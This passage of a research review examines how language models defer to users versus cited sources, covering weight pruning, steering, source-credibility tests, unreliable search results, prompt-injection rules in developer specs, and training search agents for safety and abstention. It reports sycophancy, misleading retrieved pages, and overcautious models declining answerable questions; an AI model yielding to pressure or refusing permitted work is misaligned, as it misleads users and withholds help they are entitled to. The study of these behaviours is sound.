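The same paper's comparison of models is the clearest evidence that models that defer less to users also defer less to sources. Shapira and colleagues mixed questions where the claim was false with questions where it was true and the model's first answer had been wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, so it looks much less sycophantic. But it also adopted the answers of credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and some of the corrections it rejected were right.

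Opus 5 may simply hold its first answers more firmly, which would make it harder for anyone to change them. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to separate firmness from influence. They measure how far a model's own answer *a* leads the suggested answer *x*, before and after a suggestion *s*:

$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)} - \log\frac{p(a \mid s)}{p(x \mid s)}$$

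The first term is the original lead, and the answer can flip only if the push is at least as large. If a sentence exerts the same push of 3 on two models, one with a lead of 2 may change its answer, while one with a lead of 6 will not. Nobody has published these quantities for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so the gap between them could reflect a difference in firmness (the lead), influence (the push) or both.

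Shapira and colleagues recognised this problem and also compared each model with itself, using two system prompts against sycophancy. In the milder prompt, they asked the model to avoid being too agreeable and to check the user's claims before accepting them. In the stronger one, they told it to treat those claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer just because the user objected. Neither prompt mentioned documents, experts or tools, yet both kinds of deference fell. The sizes of the two falls were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two small open models, where the comparison also included a method that edits activations.

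The comparison does not entirely rule out the possibility that the prompts also made the models firmer. The prompts harmed the small models' performance more broadly, too. The milder prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general knowledge test from 57.0% to 35.9% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 67.9% to 57.7%. Those models may respond less to sources partly because they became less competent overall.

### Pruning a thousand weights

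For a more precise intervention, Shapira and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that support sycophancy. They collected 512 cases per model in which it had abandoned a correct answer because the user suggested another or expressed doubt. For each weight *w*, they estimated what setting it to zero would do to ℓ, the loss on the sycophantic answer:

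$$\Delta(w) = -\,w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

If a weight is 0.2 and the slope of the loss is −0.5, removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1, which would make the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers first protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights, out of billions, to zero.

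After pruning, Llama's rate of yielding to the user on new questions with the same kinds of pressure fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. The rates also fell when users gave reasons or objected after an answer, although neither kind of pressure had been used to select the weights. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. The pruned models mostly kept their general abilities and their ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not simply stopped using their context.

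Pruning weakened the effect of reliable sources, even though none of the examples used to choose which weights to prune involved an outside source. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Model and claim | User, original | User, pruned | Source, original | Source, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, false claim | 5.59 | 3.63 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
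| Llama, true claim | 5.91 | 2.95 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Qwen, false claim | 16.37 | 9.42 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Qwen, true claim | 19.06 | 13.29 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Pruning Llama reduced the influence of true claims more than that of false ones, so it would be a poor method for a developer who wanted the model to resist false claims and accept true ones.

The researchers then selected weights again, using only cases in which the model followed a reliable source. The new set shared 39% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. A set chosen for factual recall shared only about 1%, so neither chance nor a common role in recalling facts can explain the overlap. But repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples reproduced 85% of the weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen. The overlap between the source and sycophancy sets is therefore a little under half of what a single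 behaviour would give.

### How far the two papers disagree

Neither paper cites the other, and neither offers the interpretation given here. Their results on the structure of deference fit together fairly well. Kumar and Chopra found nearly parallel directions with some spillover between them, and Shapira and colleagues found partly overlapping weights. Both patterns would arise if models had a common process for adopting an asserted answer, plus some mechanism that adjusts the strength of that process depending on the speaker.

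The one-trait and two-trait views differ a good deal on how much a fix for deference to users should also reduce deference to sources. Let *T* be the proportional fall in the influence of sources' false claims divided by the proportional fall in the influence of users' false claims, after an intervention fitted only to users. *T* is 0 if sources' false claims keep all their influence and 1 if they lose the same proportion of it as users' false claims do.

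| Intervention fitted to users | Fall for users | Fall for sources | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction removed, Qwen3.5 | 71% | 12% | 0.17 |
| Direction removed, GPT-OSS | 47% | 10% | 0.21 |
| Weights pruned, Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 40% | 1.15 |
| Weights pruned, Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 36% | 0.85 |

The first two rows compare shares of answers and the last two compare log-odds, so only the broad contrast is meaningful. Several differences in method could explain it. Kumar and Chopra fitted the user direction to one fixed sentence and removed it at one layer, which tends to pick out whatever is specific to that sentence. Shapira and colleagues used many wordings, in one-turn and two-turn conversations, to choose weights throughout the network, so their method favours mechanisms shared across many situations. The pruned models are also smaller and older.

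The papers may also be making different distinctions. A "verified source" differs from a user in apparent reliability as well as identity, and the updating view predicts that models will treat reliable and unreliable speakers differently. There is some evidence that models represent expertise itself in a way that can be used to change their behavior. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) describes fitting a direction to the difference between answers written in a professor's style and in a high-school pupil's style, with no speaker named. Kumar and Chopra report that subtracting this direction made models less inclined to follow experts' endorsements.

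The difference between weighing a speaker's credibility and giving in to pushback may matter more than the one between sources and users. Yao and colleagues followed five families of open models from base model to release. The base models already gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's, and across ten such comparisons, the direction of the preference stayed the same after further training in 196 of 200 cases. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, the base models mostly kept it, while every tuned model abandoned it more often than its base version did.

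In the Llama-3.1 family, tuning added this tendency to give way without much increasing the weight the models gave to claims in the prompt, whether from a professor or from the user. That goes against the updating view's account of how tuning produces sycophancy, at least for objections raised after an answer. The evidence on sources is mixed. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that the older Llama-3.0-8B followed the wrong claim of several authorities about 61% of the time before tuning and more than 90% after it. It counted changed answers, which depend on how firmly the model holds its first answer as well as on how much weight it gives the claim.

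Yao and colleagues also found that merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Users and sources may therefore sway models partly just by naming an answer. Neither of the two main papers measured how much of the effect it reported came from a neutral mention of the wrong option.

### Fixes tested only on users

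A sycophancy fix that passes a test with mistaken users may have left deference to sources almost unchanged, as removing the user direction did, or it may have made the model defer less to everyone, as the pruning did. The test can't distinguish these outcomes.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training against sycophancy makes models stubborn. They used DPO to teach four small models to keep a correct answer when the user disputed it. They then measured how often the models corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note with real evidence. Such a note is closer to a retrieved document than a label such as "verified" is. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of yielding to pressure fell by 32.9 points, but its rate of correcting itself from the note fell by 53.7 points. On questions about obscure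 people and things, its rate of yielding fell by 41.9 points, but its correction rate rose by 9.6.

The damage is therefore possible but not certain. Ma and colleagues report a trade-off on three of four question sets in each of the three models that learned to resist pressure, but they count small losses, including one of 3 points. Training Llama on both goals at once removed the large loss on the fact-checking questions while keeping most of the resistance to pressure. On a set of mathematical problems, however, the same model yielded more often after the joint training than before.

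*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the measured trade-off between resisting pressure and correcting mistakes depends on how much a model may write before it answers. Shapira and colleagues allowed only an option letter, and Kumar and Chopra asked for one short sentence, so both studies may have measured first reactions that the models would have revised if allowed to write more.

Developers should at least test each fix with true and false claims from both users and sources. Kumar and Chopra reduced Qwen3.5's agreement with false sources from 42.7% to 5.2% by removing the authority direction, but they did not check whether the model could still benefit from a correct source.

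### Running both interventions on the same models

Researchers would have to apply both methods to the same models to settle the disagreement. They should vary who makes a claim independently of how reliable that speaker is said to be, for instance by including a user with a verified record and a source without one. Each claim would appear in the same position and in several matched wordings. Some claims would be true and others false, and a neutral mention of the answer would serve as a baseline. Researchers should also measure how much the claims shift answers that the models hold equally firmly, so that a general tendency to keep answers isn't mistaken for resistance to a particular kind of speaker.

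The researchers would then use users' claims alone to fit a direction, choose weights to prune and run a round of DPO, adjusting the strength of each method until all three reduced the influence of those claims by the same proportion. Deference to users and to sources would be one trait for practical purposes if *T* were near 1 for all three methods, and two if it were near 0. A low *T* for the direction and a high *T* for pruning in the same models would mean that the current disagreement comes from the methods.

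A further pruning test could zero only the sycophancy weights that are not also in the set selected for reliable sources. If the model then deferred less to users but no less to sources, developers could reduce sycophancy without making the model worse at learning from documents. If it also deferred less to sources, the two behaviours would depend on each other more than the overlap of 30 to 39% suggests.

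## Whether models tell good sources from bad

Deferring to sources is useful only if a model can tell which ones to trust. The leading developers ask for this judgment in their guidelines for model behavior.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) tells Claude to treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information rather than commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take them into account but act on what the user wants. Claude should also judge how reliable the material is. It can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of low-quality websites.

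OpenAI has had a similar rule about instructions since the first version of its Model Spec. In that version, instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow" (quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). OpenAI loosened the rule slightly in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, if a user asks an agent to repair a program and an error message includes an instruction to install a missing component, the user would probably want the agent to follow it.

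The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganised the guidance around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the rule about quoted instructions has probably survived. These documents describe developers' aims, and OpenAI conceded in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its released models did not yet fully reflect the spec.

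Instructions in a web page are easier for a model to handle than claims. The model can ignore every instruction, such as "Recommend this clinic", without judging the page. But retrieval exists to supply claims, so the model has to judge whether to believe one such as "This clinic cures migraine".

Models can resist instructions hidden in a web page and still be misled by other unreliable content. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) added one unreliable page to genuine search results in *SafeSearch*, a different paper from the one of the same name on harmful requests. They ran GPT-4.1-mini as a deep research agent, which splits a question into several searches and reviews what it finds. Instructions hidden in the page affected its answer in 9.4% of trials, and misinformation did in 77.2%. GPT-5 with a search tool never followed the hidden instructions, but other kinds of unreliable page still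 misled it.

### Which sources win a disagreement

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether the kind of source matters when everything else is equal. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. One table might be attributed to a newspaper and the other to a social media account. The source names were invented too, so the models could not recognise the sources or check the facts from memory.

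The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed a model's answer:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Here *P(A)* is the probability the model gives to the answer in the first source's table. If naming the sources raises *P(A)* from 50% to 65%, the model's preference for the first source is 15 points. Each pair appeared in both orders because models also tend to favour answers based on their position.

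All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one marked "No source available". They also ranked the sources very similarly, with government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media accounts. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

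Some of these preferences were weak. Gemma-3-4B preferred government agencies to unsourced claims by 29.6 points, but to social media accounts by only 3.4 points.

Repetition overturned the ranking in every model. When one social media account's table appeared twice and the government's appeared once, the preference shifted towards the account by 30 points on average. When two accounts each had a copy of the table, the shift was similar, at 34 points. When a single table named both accounts in its heading, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government. Two accounts supported the claim in both of these last two cases, so repeating the text had much more influence than the number of sources.

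Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake. Suppose there are two equally plausible answers, and that an account is right 60% of the time and a government agency 90%. If they disagree, the account's answer has about a 14% chance of being correct. A second, independent account that agrees with the first raises the chance to 20%, while the first account repeating itself leaves it at 14%. In both cases, the model should still give the agency's answer. This matters for retrieval because websites often copy each other, so a search can return several copies of the same claim.

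Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The effect shrank more when they trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between government agencies and social media accounts, it fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, although the training had used only newspapers and private individuals.

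When the researchers asked the models which of two sources was more credible, the answers differed somewhat from the models' behaviour. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour and significantly stronger. In 38, it was the reverse. A developer who asks a model in chat which sources it considers credible will therefore get only a rough idea of which ones it will follow.

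Few of the models were likely to answer that a conflict couldn't be settled. In one version of the test, they could choose "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 gave that option a probability below 3% even when neither table had a source, which left nothing in the prompt to favour either answer. The models had to choose without reasoning first, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so current commercial models may handle such conflicts better.

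### A source with a stated record

A label such as "newspaper" only hints at a source's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, September 2026), an audit of four models, stated reliability as a number. It used difficult multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. Each question appeared first alone and then with a sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option C". In the misleading versions, the sentence always named the same wrong option.

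The table shows how often, in per cent, models switched to that option after first answering correctly. The last two columns are for when the sentence credited the option to a subject expert or to a student who had guessed.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | Subject expert | Student's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 | 66.0 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 | 37.0 | 5.4 |
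| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 37.0 | 34.7 |

It is tempting to conclude that Gemma is gullible and GPT-5.4 has good judgment. But nothing in the prompt showed that the source was wrong this time, and a source that is right 90% of the time is strong evidence. Suppose a question has *n* options and the source is right with probability *r*, with its mistakes falling evenly on the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the model should then multiply the odds of the source's answer against its own by

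$$\frac{r\,(n-1)}{1-r}$$

With ten options, this factor is 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 9 for one that is right 50% of the time, and 81 for one that is right 90% of the time.

Suppose a model considers its own answer 40 times as likely as the source's. If the source is right half the time, the model should keep its answer, which is still more than four times as likely. If the source is right 90% of the time, the model should switch, because the source's answer is now about twice as likely. A model that considered its own answer 1,000 times as likely should keep it in both cases.

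How often a model should switch therefore depends on how confident it was, which Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure. The models were probably unsure of many of their correct answers, since they got only 49% of the questions right without help. Models also switched much more often on harder questions. When a misleading sentence attributed its claim to an expert, a majority, a student or another AI, models switched on 6.6% of the English questions that the other three models had all answered correctly, and on 27.8% of those that none of the other three had answered correctly.

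Gemma's rates rise with the source's reliability, as they should, but we can't tell whether they rise by the right amount. GPT-5.4's steady rates could mean that it was confident in its answers or that it ignored useful evidence. In Kumar and Chopra's test, though, a note from a "verified source" changed 44.7% of its correct answers. Qwen's results are the hardest to defend, because it followed a source that was right 20% of the time about as often as one that was right 90% of the time.

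The updating view predicts that more reliable sources have more influence. Gemma clearly fits this prediction, and so does Claude at 90%. GPT-5.4 barely fits it, and Qwen doesn't.

Ignoring all such claims would be a poor solution, because the models answered 84.9% of the questions correctly when the sentence credited the correct option to an expert, compared with 49.9% when it contained only irrelevant filler. But a source's stated accuracy is an unverified claim, and anyone can write on a web page that they are right 90% of the time. A model that responds to the stated number can use information about reliability, but good judgment also requires checking where the number came from. The models in this audit had no way to do that. They could return only a letter, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could.

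Small differences in the table may not be meaningful. Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often the filler sentence led models to switch to the same wrong option, so rates such as Claude's 2.6% and 2.1% have no baseline. Claude also failed to give a usable letter in 11% of its responses to the four unnumbered sources. The researchers excluded these responses, although some may have been reasonable objections to the claim.

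### The pages a search returns

To estimate how often ordinary searches return poor pages, Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a plausible query for each of 1,000 imaginary users. They collected up to ten Google results per query, 8,933 in all. GPT-4.1 judged 380 of these (4.3%) to be probable content farms, which publish shallow, keyword-stuffed articles to attract search traffic.

So at most 38% of the queries returned a content farm, and fewer if some returned several. The estimate is rough because it relies on a model's judgment. It also leaves out other kinds of unreliable pages, such as sponsored content and pages with mistakes on reputable sites.

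The same researchers then tested whether search results changed a model's health advice. They asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions, first without a search tool and then with Google Search. Its answer changed for 46 questions. The researchers read these answers and found that the model had usually become more accepting of a risky or unproven treatment, often after finding anecdotal blogs.

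The 4.6% figure is not an estimate of the rate for health questions in general, because Dong and colleagues concentrated on obscure questions without settled answers, which are more likely to bring up poor pages. A few answers might also have changed if they had just asked the model the same question twice. On the other hand, they counted only changes between yes and no, so the total would exclude a case where the model still recommended against a treatment but dropped a warning about its side effects.

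A single bad page can still be costly. In one reported incident, ChatGPT gave a developer code from an unreliable page on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Using the code exposed the developer's private key, and the developer lost about $2,500.

### Retrieving a page and believing it

For a bad page to affect an answer, the system has to retrieve it and the model has to rely on it. If the model would not make the same claim from memory,

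$$P(\text{bad claim in answer}) = P(\text{page in prompt}) \times P(\text{claim adopted} \mid \text{page in prompt})$$

Two systems can repeat bad claims equally often for different reasons. One might retrieve a bad page in 5% of searches and repeat its claim 80% of the time. Another might retrieve a bad page in 40% of searches and repeat its claim 10% of the time. Both would repeat a bad claim in 4% of their answers, but the first needs a model less likely to accept bad claims, and the second needs a better search engine.

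Dong and colleagues gave 17 models the same genuine search results plus one unreliable page, so any difference between the models must come from how they used the pages. The unreliable page misled the most resistant model in 18.4% of trials and GPT-4.1-mini in 90.5%.

GPT-4.1-mini was better at spotting unreliable pages than its answers suggest. When it only had to screen pages, it identified 44.2% of the unreliable ones, but when answering questions, it avoided being misled in only 9.5% of trials. If the two figures cover the same pages, in at least a third of trials it relied on a page that it would have rejected as a screener. Warning it in the prompt about unreliable websites helped little, while screening the pages first roughly halved misleading answers.

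This gives the chat-bound view some support, because the model could judge whether a page was reliable when asked directly but often failed to do so when answering from sources. A simpler explanation is that screening is a single task, while answering a question requires the model to do several things at once.

More searching also helped. The unreliable page misled GPT-4.1-mini in 49.9% of trials when the researchers required three searches, and in 36.7% when they required nine. That page appeared only in the first set of results, so the model may have used the later results to check it. Schuster and colleagues' findings suggest that the additional genuine pages may instead have helped simply by repeating the correct claim more often. If so, extra searches would stop helping once bad pages outnumbered good ones.

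To test whether a model is responding to a source's name or to the quality of its text, researchers can keep the text the same and swap only the names, as Schuster and colleagues did. They can also keep the name and vary the quality of the text, for instance by removing the evidence for a claim.

Evaluations of real services usually mix all of these effects. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) studied a service that the University of Iceland was preparing before a referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of editor-approved articles and once by searching the web. Experts flagged at least one cited source in 35% of the web-search answers they reviewed, almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged sources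 from the archive much less often, and only for being out of date. The archive lacked answers to many questions, but the models' responses usually indicated this.

The 35% is a share of answers, not sources. If each answer cited five sources, and each source had an independent one-in-twelve chance of being poor, about 35% of answers would cite at least one poor source. Readers would have had trouble noticing the problem, because fluent, relevant answers were no more likely than other answers to have sound sources.

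The service's developers had told the model to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs and partisan sites, and had given it a list of trusted websites. In a separate test, Einarsson and colleagues found that the list raised the share of citations to those websites only from 12% to 21%. The model may have passed over trusted pages, but its searches may also have seldom returned them, because of the search engine or the queries the model wrote. A record of every search result would help to distinguish these explanations by showing whether the model had trusted pages to choose from.

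Einarsson and colleagues also cite a 2026 report by Germain about a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal web page. Within a day, mainstream AI assistants were repeating it as fact. A better ranking of sources might not have prevented this, because an invented claim often has no competing account and a search for it may return little besides the planted page. A preference for newspapers over personal pages helps only if a newspaper has covered the claim. If a personal page is the only support, the model can still attribute the claim to that page and say it found no confirmation.

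## Whether training can make the behaviours carry over

If models behave differently with documents because their training included few of them, developers should be able to fix the problem by adding more. This missing-data explanation, a version of the chat-bound view, predicts that preference pairs with documents in the prompt will restore the lost behaviour, and will do so better than the same pairs without documents.

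### How many documents the training data contains

Published figures only roughly support the premise that alignment data is mostly short. *LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that long inputs made up 0.1% of the data Meta used to align Llama 3.1, that is, to turn the base model into a chat model. The paper says such shares are low because human judgments become expensive and less reliable when the judge has to read a long text first. The usual test data for reward models is short too. Prompts in RewardBench, the best-known test set, average 47 words or tokens.

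Neither figure gives the share of preference pairs that contain retrieved documents. The Llama estimate covers alignment as a whole, and the length of an input doesn't show whether it contains retrieved documents. Many developers would count five paragraphs of Wikipedia as short, while a long input may be a computer program or a novel. A model learns nothing about when to refuse from a pair that rewards a good summary of a novel.

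### Judging answers written from documents

Adding documents to the preference pairs helps only if the judge can still tell which answer is better. In *RAG-RewardBench*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this for 45 reward models, using 1,485 pairs of answers to questions with retrieved documents. They had 24 language models write the answers and four commercial models rate them, then dropped answers on which the raters disagreed. The remaining preferences had a correlation of 0.84 with human preferences.

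The table shows how often six of the judges picked the better answer, in per cent. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | General helpfulness | Citation | General harmlessness | Abstention | Conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 85.9 | 68.1 | 91.6 | 74.2 | 83.2 |
| Nemotron-70B-Reward | 72.9 | 58.2 | 70.3 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
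| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.2 | 71.1 | 46.8 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| Tülu-3-8B-RM | 78.6 | 69.2 | 30.3 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 76.7 | 66.2 | 23.2 | 64.5 | 71.7 |

Skywork-Critic-70B had the best overall score, 78.3%. Jin and colleagues conclude that scores drop in the cases specific to retrieval, which are citation, abstention, conflicting documents and reasoning across several documents. That holds fairly well for citation and reasoning, but many judges did better on abstention and conflicting documents than on general harmlessness. On harmlessness, Athene-RM-8B picked the worse answer in more than three-quarters of the pairs, so training a model on its scores for such prompts could make the model less safe.

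The benchmark doesn't show that the documents caused these errors, because it didn't test the judges on the same pairs without the documents. Athene might judge harm just as poorly in chat.

Jin and colleagues also found that models trained for retrieval matched these preferences only 0.6% better than the models they started from. They called for preference training on retrieval itself, and several groups have since tried it.

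### Copying preferences from short inputs to long ones

Chen and colleagues need no new human judgments because they have a model produce its own preference pairs. They take a document of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, extract a chunk of up to 32,000 tokens, and ask the model to write an instruction that can be answered from the chunk alone. The model then answers the instruction twice, once with the chunk and once with the whole document. The answer from the chunk, *y_S*, is labelled as chosen and the answer from the whole document, *y_L*, as rejected.

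With *x_S* for the short input and *x_L* for the long one, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_S) - g(y_L)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x_L)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x_S)}$$

where π_old is the model before this training and π_new is the model in training. The loss differs from ordinary DPO in the denominator of *g*. Ordinary DPO would compare the new model with the old model reading the whole document, which is the very task the old model does badly. LongPO compares it with the old model reading the chunk.

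This raised Mistral-7B's score on ∞Bench, which tests question answering and summarisation on very long texts, by 25.45 points to 39.27. A version of GPT-4 scored 34.81. The model also kept its performance on short prompts, whereas ordinary fine-tuning and DPO on long texts lowered it by 10 to 20 points on most tasks.

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SoLoPO*, split the job into two parts. The model learns preferences from short inputs only, and a penalty discourages it from valuing the chosen answer *y_w* differently when irrelevant text surrounds the same information. Leaving out some constants, the loss is

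$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}(x_{\text{short}}) + \alpha\, s\big(\,|r(x_{\text{short}}, y_w) - r(x_{\text{long}}, y_w)|\,\big)$$

where *s* grows with the gap between the two rewards and α sets the weight of the penalty. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on a single set of questions, it improved on texts of other lengths and subjects. It also trained faster, cutting the time for DPO by 52% with inputs of 9,000 tokens.

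The main benchmarks for both methods test comprehension and general ability, not refusal or hedging. Chen and colleagues also filtered "censored" answers out of LongPO's training data, which left few refusals to carry over. In both methods, even the short input contains a text. A single paragraph was enough to weaken refusal in An and colleagues' test, so copying a model's behaviour from a short document to a long one could copy the weakened refusal.

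Developers could adapt the idea to refusal by using the question alone as the short input, the same question with harmless documents as the long input, and the model's refusal in chat as the chosen answer. This would not work for hedging, because both methods assume that the short input contains everything the answer depends on. That is usually true of a harmful request, but a factual question without its documents lacks the evidence that should determine how confident the answer is. Training on the chat answer would teach the model to keep hedging even after it had read a good source.

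### A search agent trained for safety

*SafeSearch* used reinforcement learning to train refusal of harmful requests directly in search agents. The experiment covered two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but not the Mistral model that had been safest without search.

The training mixed 79,168 factual questions with 12,204 instructions from WildTeaming, a collection of adversarial prompts. The agent earned a reward for answering a factual question correctly. For WildTeaming instructions, an unsafe answer scored −1.5, and a safe one scored between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful it was. A judge model also rated each search query. A safe query earned the agent a small reward, and an unsafe query earned it a penalty 3.5 times as large.

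The table shows results for the larger model on 313 harmful instructions from StrongREJECT, which the training did not use, and on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. All the trained versions in the table were trained with the same algorithm, PPO.

| Version | Harmful answers | Ran a search for a harmful request | Helpfulness of safe answers (1–4) | Correct on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 14.3% | – | 2.15 | 19.7% |
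| Search agent, no further training | 27.3% | not reported | 2.19 | 28.1% |
| Trained for correct answers only | 36.3% | 68.6% | 2.24 | 38.3% |
| Also rewarded for safe answers | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.61 | 37.0% |
| Also rewarded for safe, helpful answers | 5.8% | 27.9% | 2.36 | 37.7% |
| Full reward, including queries | 0.2% | 4.9% | 2.65 | 39.8% |

The full reward almost eliminated harmful answers on this set without reducing accuracy. It worked less well on the 3-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 15% of the StrongREJECT instructions and 48.9% of the WildTeaming ones.

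Training for correct answers alone increased harmful answers under PPO, but with a different algorithm, GRPO, it reduced them on StrongREJECT from 27.3% to 20.0%. So training for usefulness doesn't inevitably make the agent less safe.

The success of the full reward fits the missing-data explanation, but two other explanations are possible. After training, the agent hardly ever searched when it received a harmful request, so it mostly answered without documents. It may have learned to avoid the situation in which its refusals weakened. It also gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model did without search, which suggests that the training added caution rather than just preserving the model's existing caution. Training a copy on the same harmful instructions without a search tool, and then testing it with one, would show whether practice with search was necessary.

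Filtering search queries and results had little effect. For the agent trained only for correct answers, blocking unsafe queries reduced the harmful rate from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents instead reduced it to 35.2%. This agrees with An and colleagues' finding that most of the unsafe answers followed harmless documents.

HotpotQA's questions don't sound dangerous, so they can't be used to test whether the trained agent refuses too many harmless requests. Over-refusal is a risk, since earlier safety training made SafePATH and STAR-1 refuse many harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

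### What models lose when they learn to abstain

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, measured the drawbacks of training models to acknowledge missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and gave models access to the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The wiki contained answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 concerned features that appeared later, such as copper horse armour. The correct response to those was to say that the information was missing. A model got no credit for denying that copper horse armour existed, because it had no basis for the claim.

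For ordinary models, the average rate of correct abstention across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with five passages. But it fell to 46.4% when the models could search for more passages, while accuracy barely changed. In one example, a model's response correctly stated that its passages did not mention the Sulfur Cube, a new creature. After more searching, the model found a page on the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same.

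Thakur and colleagues then tested models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Trust-Align used preference pairs to teach models to answer only from documents and decline otherwise. Abstain-R1 used reinforcement learning without documents. In the table, the attempt rates for the two original Qwen models are derived from their accuracy figures.

| Model | Correctly abstains | Attempts answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
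|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

Trust-Align 7B lost more than half of its accuracy, mostly because it so often declined to answer. When it attempted an answer, it scored 57.4%, close to the original model's 60.5%. The original model scored 52.4% on the questions that Trust-Align 7B declined, so it was possible to answer many of them.

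The test differed slightly from Trust-Align's training because it also accepted answers from memory, but that explains only a small part of the loss. Trust-Align 7B declined 57.3% of the answerable questions, although the standard search returned the passage with the answer for 91% of them. It must therefore have declined at least 48% of the answerable questions even though it had the relevant passage.

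Some of Abstain-R1's caution came from its prompt. When Thakur and colleagues gave the original 3B model the same prompt, its rate of correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% for Abstain-R1. The trained models differed from other models in the study mainly by abstaining on more questions instead of trying to answer them. They were not clearly better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

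### Training a model to follow the text

Context-DPO works in the opposite direction by rewarding models for following the supplied text, which is useful when the documents are nearly always right but harmful when they are often wrong.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, give this trade-off a mathematical form. An answer scores +1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if the model abstains. Let π be the share of cases in which the supplied text is right. For any rule that ignores π, the average score is

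$$S(\pi) = \pi\, S_{\text{right text}} + (1-\pi)\, S_{\text{wrong text}}$$

which is a straight line. They did not test Context-DPO, but they did test other methods that favour the text or the model's memory. With the text right, FaithfulRAG, which follows the text, scored 71.4 on a scale from −100 to 100. With the text wrong, it scored −74.1. Astute RAG, which relies more on memory, scored 40.1 and −8.4. The two lines cross at about 68%, so following the text is the better policy only if it is right more often than that.

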